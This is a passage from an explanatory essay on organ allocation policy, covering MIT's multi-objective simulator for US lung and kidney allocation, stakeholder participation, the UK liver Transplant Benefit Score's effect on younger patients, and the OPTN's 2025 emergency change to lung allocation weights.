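The simulator has weaknesses besides its limited ability to predict how doctors will respond to a new rule. Papalexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survival after a transplant is hard to predict because it depends partly on each hospital's expertise, which the data do not record, so they concentrated on deaths on the waiting list. That is a sensible response to poor data, but the committee could learn much less from the trade-off curves about survival after a transplant, one of the two outcomes it had weighted most heavily.

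### Kidneys and faster simulation

The MIT team has since worked with UNOS on kidneys, pancreases, hearts and livers. In March 2023, Bertsimas said that a kidney protocol would soon go to policymakers. At SERC's symposium in May 2025, he presented work on kidneys, including an algorithm that examines criteria such as location, mortality and age in 14 seconds, down from six hours. According to the MIT Alumni Association, James Alcorn of UNOS said in a video shown there that his organization used to need a couple of months to look at a handful of scenarios and could now look at thousands in minutes.

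These figures cover only the time analysts take to compare policies, and changing a policy takes longer. The lung weights went to the committee in March 2021 and took effect two years later. In November 2026, Shin and colleagues still described the national move to continuous distribution as gradual.

The method isn't specific to organs. Papalexopoulos's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Optimization for Public Policy*, which Bertsimas and Trichakis supervised, also studies how school districts can balance families' preferences against the cost of buses.

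### Who takes part

The 2022 paper says that its tool lets "all stakeholders, regardless of their technical expertise" take part more effectively. The lung case supports the more modest claim that patients had a voice in the decisions, since the committee includes elected transplant recipients as well as clinicians. But recipients have already received a lung, and they may see the rules differently from someone who is still waiting or a family whose relative died on the list. *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, a 2012 study, had already noted that it was unclear how much patient representatives contribute to allocation policy.

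The OPTN did give the public a different tool, an online dashboard that let anyone change the weights and see how the ranking of patients changed, as slides in Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021) show. It helps people understand the score, but they still have to think about weights, which ethics-by-design is supposed to spare them. The MIT dashboard, which starts from outcomes, went to UNOS. Papalexopoulos and colleagues describe how its analyses informed the committee, but give no example of patients outside the committee using it to explore policies. They argue that community groups have most to offer in deciding which outcomes to aim for. A public version of the MIT dashboard would be a good test of that, and there is no obvious technical obstacle to making one.

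The simulator leaves out people whom no hospital has put on the waiting list, so a committee can easily mistake equal transplant rates among listed patients for equal access.

Even if everyone took part, it isn't clear how much authority their preferences should have. The kidney patients in the 2012 study rarely argued for maximizing the total health gain from scarce organs. They thought anyone who would live longer or better with a transplant should have priority. If most patients feel that way, a committee that minimizes deaths is partly overruling them. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* holds that public preferences can't settle the matter alone and suggests that policymakers rank and balance ethical values openly. The MIT team's trade-off curves fit that approach well.

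Cambridge University Press's account of why stakeholders have this power is more sceptical. In that account, handing life-and-death rules to the transplant community made it easier for legislators to avoid blame from constituents who wanted better treatment. This arrangement also brings in practical knowledge that legislators lack, so both explanations can be true.

### The UK liver score

In 2018 Britain's National Health Service began ranking liver patients with a Transplant Benefit Score, which predicts how long a patient would live over the next five years with a given liver and without it. Patients with the largest difference between the two come first. The score's effect on younger patients came to light only after it was in use, and press reports in 2023 drew attention to younger patients who ranked low no matter how ill they were.

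Narayanan and three co-authors argued in 2024 that the five-year limit was a large part of the problem. A 30-year-old who might live for another 40 years after a transplant gets credit for at most five, the same as a 65-year-old. The ranking then depends mainly on who is likely to die soonest without a transplant, and the model tends to predict that older patients will die sooner. *Beyond generic principles* cites reviews in which machine learning models predict transplant outcomes better than older scores, but even a perfect five-year prediction would leave out the later decades of a young person's life.

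The US lung score also counts only the first five years after the transplant. But in this case, SRTR broke down its simulated results by age before the board voted. The results showed more transplants for patients aged 18 to 49 and fewer for those aged 65 and over, so anyone who thought this was unfair had a chance to object. Publishing results by group is therefore a safeguard, but only for the groups that someone thinks to include, and only if the predictions are right. The MIT dashboard had a table for blood type from the start.

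### Organs offered out of sequence

Agreeing on a rule is also of limited use if the people placing organs don't follow it. They sometimes skip patients at the top of the list, usually to place an organ before it deteriorates. This is called allocation out of sequence. Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* argues that breaking a policy one-fifth of the time undermines its legitimacy. The economists Ashlagi and Roth, in *Out of Sequence Offers*, reply that because offers take time and organs don't last, efficiency sometimes requires improving the chance of reaching a patient who will accept. Both points can be true. If strict order wastes organs, the rule needs an explicit exception that people have publicly debated, so that staff don't have to improvise one.

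In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reported that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had risen and that the rise correlated with the 2023 policy. The OPTN's board responded that November with an emergency change, which took effect in May 2026. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that the change raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduced every other weight proportionally. The weight on waiting list survival, for example, fell from 25% to about 23.6%. The board also replaced the two distance scales with one.

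A small shift like this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that patient A has a placement rating of 1, and that patient B, who is farther away, has a rating of 0.4 but leads by 8 points on everything else. Under the old weights, A gains 6 points from being closer and B stays ahead by 2. Under the new ones, A gains 9 points, B's lead on everything else shrinks to about 7.6, and the lung goes to A. (This leaves aside the new distance scale.)

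The lung committee had unanimously opposed the change, and the board did not ask for public comment first. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), a patient group's campaign page, says that early modelling pointed to more deaths among high-risk patients who are hard to match. According to the foundation, ISHLT also objected that the board had not shown that the change would work, and warned that it could hurt patients with type O blood and highly sensitized patients, whose antibodies rule out many donors. The OPTN expects shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance, but concedes that the change will not eliminate out-of-sequence allocation.

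SRTR had already simulated a weight of 15% in the earlier trade-off analysis, and the committee had chosen 10% because a higher weight reduced travel but led to more deaths. But that analysis assumed that hospitals would follow the rules, so it could not show whether giving more weight to distance would stop people from skipping the list, which was the board's main reason for acting. Shin and colleagues suggest that newer simulators could compare the two pathways. Analysts can now test thousands of policies in minutes, and the board would have had a much stronger case if it had commissioned such a comparison before the vote.

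Public comment followed and closed on July 3, 2026. According to the minutes of the board's November meeting (OPTN (2025)), an emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it after the comment period. Without such action, the change to the lung weights would expire in May 2027.
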